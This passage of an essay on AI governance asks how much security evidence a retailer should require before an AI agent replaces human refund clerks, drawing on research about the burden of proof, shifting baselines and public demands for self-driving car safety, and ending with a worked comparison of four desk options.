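Suppose attacks on the agent must succeed less than 0.2% of the time for it to match the clerks, and it has resisted all 500 attacks in a test. The result shows only that the attack success rate is probably below 0.6%. This doesn't establish whether the agent is as secure as the clerks, so the decision depends on whether the company had to prove that it is or a critic had to prove that it isn't.

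There are good reasons to ask the company. It chose to make the change, expects to profit from it, and controls the agent, the logs and the fraud records. Customers can't run 1,500 test attacks on the company's desk.

Texas regulators let operators of automated vehicles certify for themselves that they meet the state's requirements, according to FOX 4's *Poll*. Respondents in a poll of Texans wanted a stricter rule, under which the state would revoke Tesla's permission to run its Robotaxi service until the company showed that the service was safe. In Austin, 73% of respondents said Tesla should not be operating the service.

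On the other hand, nobody had to show that the clerks' desk was secure before it opened. Chen and colleagues note that organisations may resist measuring how well their human reviewers perform, even when they could. If only the AI system has to be shown to be secure, an insecure process can stay in use because it came first.

The company could therefore provide more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to reverse. A one-month trial on claims under $20, with all the clerks still employed, would need little evidence beforehand, and the trial itself would produce more. Dismissing the clerks or giving the agent access to customers' addresses should require much stronger evidence.

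### Should the bar rise as AI improves?

Once the clerks have left, the company has to decide what to compare next year's agent with. If it uses this year's agent, security can decline without any single update failing the test. Suppose the company accepts any update that raises losses by no more than 5% over the previous version. After 20 updates, losses could be 2.65 times the original level (1.05²⁰). Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect among AI developers, who use many different baselines to report how much risk a new model adds.

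*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently state whether their baseline includes AI models that are already available. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies let them weaken safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. These policies concern harm people might do with a model, but a retailer could justify weaker security in the same way, by comparing its fraud losses with those of a careless rival.

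Keeping the clerks' record as a permanent minimum would prevent this decline. But if a $500 software change would halve customers' losses and the company refused to make it, customers could reasonably object, even if the agent already had a better record than the clerks. Safety engineers apply a principle to such cases that Ziosi and colleagues describe as reducing risk to "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". Under this principle, the required level of security rises as protection becomes cheaper.

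A simpler rule would make each year's best result the next year's minimum, but this could backfire. A retailer whose agent loses $400 a year couldn't switch to one that loses $500 and speaks ten more languages, even though the clerks it used before lost $4,000. The retailer might also test less thoroughly to avoid setting a record it would have to match.

### What people demand of machines

Research on self-driving cars suggests that many people want machines to be much safer than humans. Liu and colleagues showed 1,048 people in South Korea and China a series of accident rates and asked how acceptable each was. Some participants judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. From the answers, the researchers calculated how much safer self-driving cars would have to be for the same share of people to accept them as accept human-driven cars. Measured by deaths, they would have to be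 5.5 times as safe in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found that only 11% of people in the United States would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a further experiment, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Telling people about their tendency to overrate themselves lowered the level of safety they wanted from human drivers, but had no detectable effect on the level they wanted from self-driving cars.

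These answers may not predict what people will tolerate. South Korea's actual road death rate was about eight times the rate that half of the Korean participants said they would accept from human drivers, yet people there still use the roads. An older approach, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Starr, infers acceptable risk from the risks society already lives with. On that view, a new technology with similar benefits only needs to be as safe as the old one.

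Experience may also change attitudes. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car, so most survey answers come from people who never have. A survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center found that those who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely to feel comfortable riding in one alone. But people who were already comfortable with the idea may have been more willing to try one.

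All of this research concerns accidents, and people might judge attacks differently. Betrayal aversion, a stronger reaction to harm from something meant to protect, could apply to attacks too. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people awarded fire victims more damages when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had. Customers might resent a leak more if the retailer had advertised its agent as protection against fraud.

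The answers also depend on who bears the risk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists suffer disproportionately from drivers' mistakes, so they have more to gain from replacing drivers. A retailer that asked only its managers how much risk to accept would miss the views of customers whose addresses could leak.

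### Four rankings of one refund desk

Suppose the retailer can keep its clerks or use one of three agents. The open agent is the one in the cost-benefit example. The capped agent pays only small refunds to the original card and has no access to addresses. The double-checked agent has the same limits, and a clerk examines every claim before payment.

| Desk | Retailer's yearly fraud loss | Extra yearly loss to customers | Other yearly benefits |
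|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | $4,000 | None | None |
| Open agent | $27,200 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Capped agent | $3,000 | None | $120,000 |
| Double-checked agent | $700 | None | $20,000 |

For this comparison, the margin requires the AI system's losses to be at most a fifth of the clerks', and the fixed limit on losses is $2,000 a year for any desk.

| Position | Clerks | Open agent | Capped agent | Double-checked agent |
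|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Set the standard | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| More secure | Set the standard | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Weigh benefits against losses | Fourth | Second | First | Third |
| Absolute | Fail | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Under parity, the retailer could choose either agent, and it would probably choose the capped one because it saves more. The margin rules out the capped agent, even though that agent loses less than the clerks do. If the double-checked agent weren't available, the retailer would then have to keep the clerks and lose $1,000 more each year than with the capped agent.

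Weighing ranks the capped agent first, with a net gain of $121,000 against $96,800 for the open one. But if $100,000 of the capped agent's benefits went to the retailer and the rest to customers, a retailer that counted only its own money would choose the open agent, because it would gain $126,800 from that one and $101,000 from the capped one. The absolute ranking depends on the limit. At $5,000, the clerks and the capped agent would pass too, and at $500 all four desks would fail.
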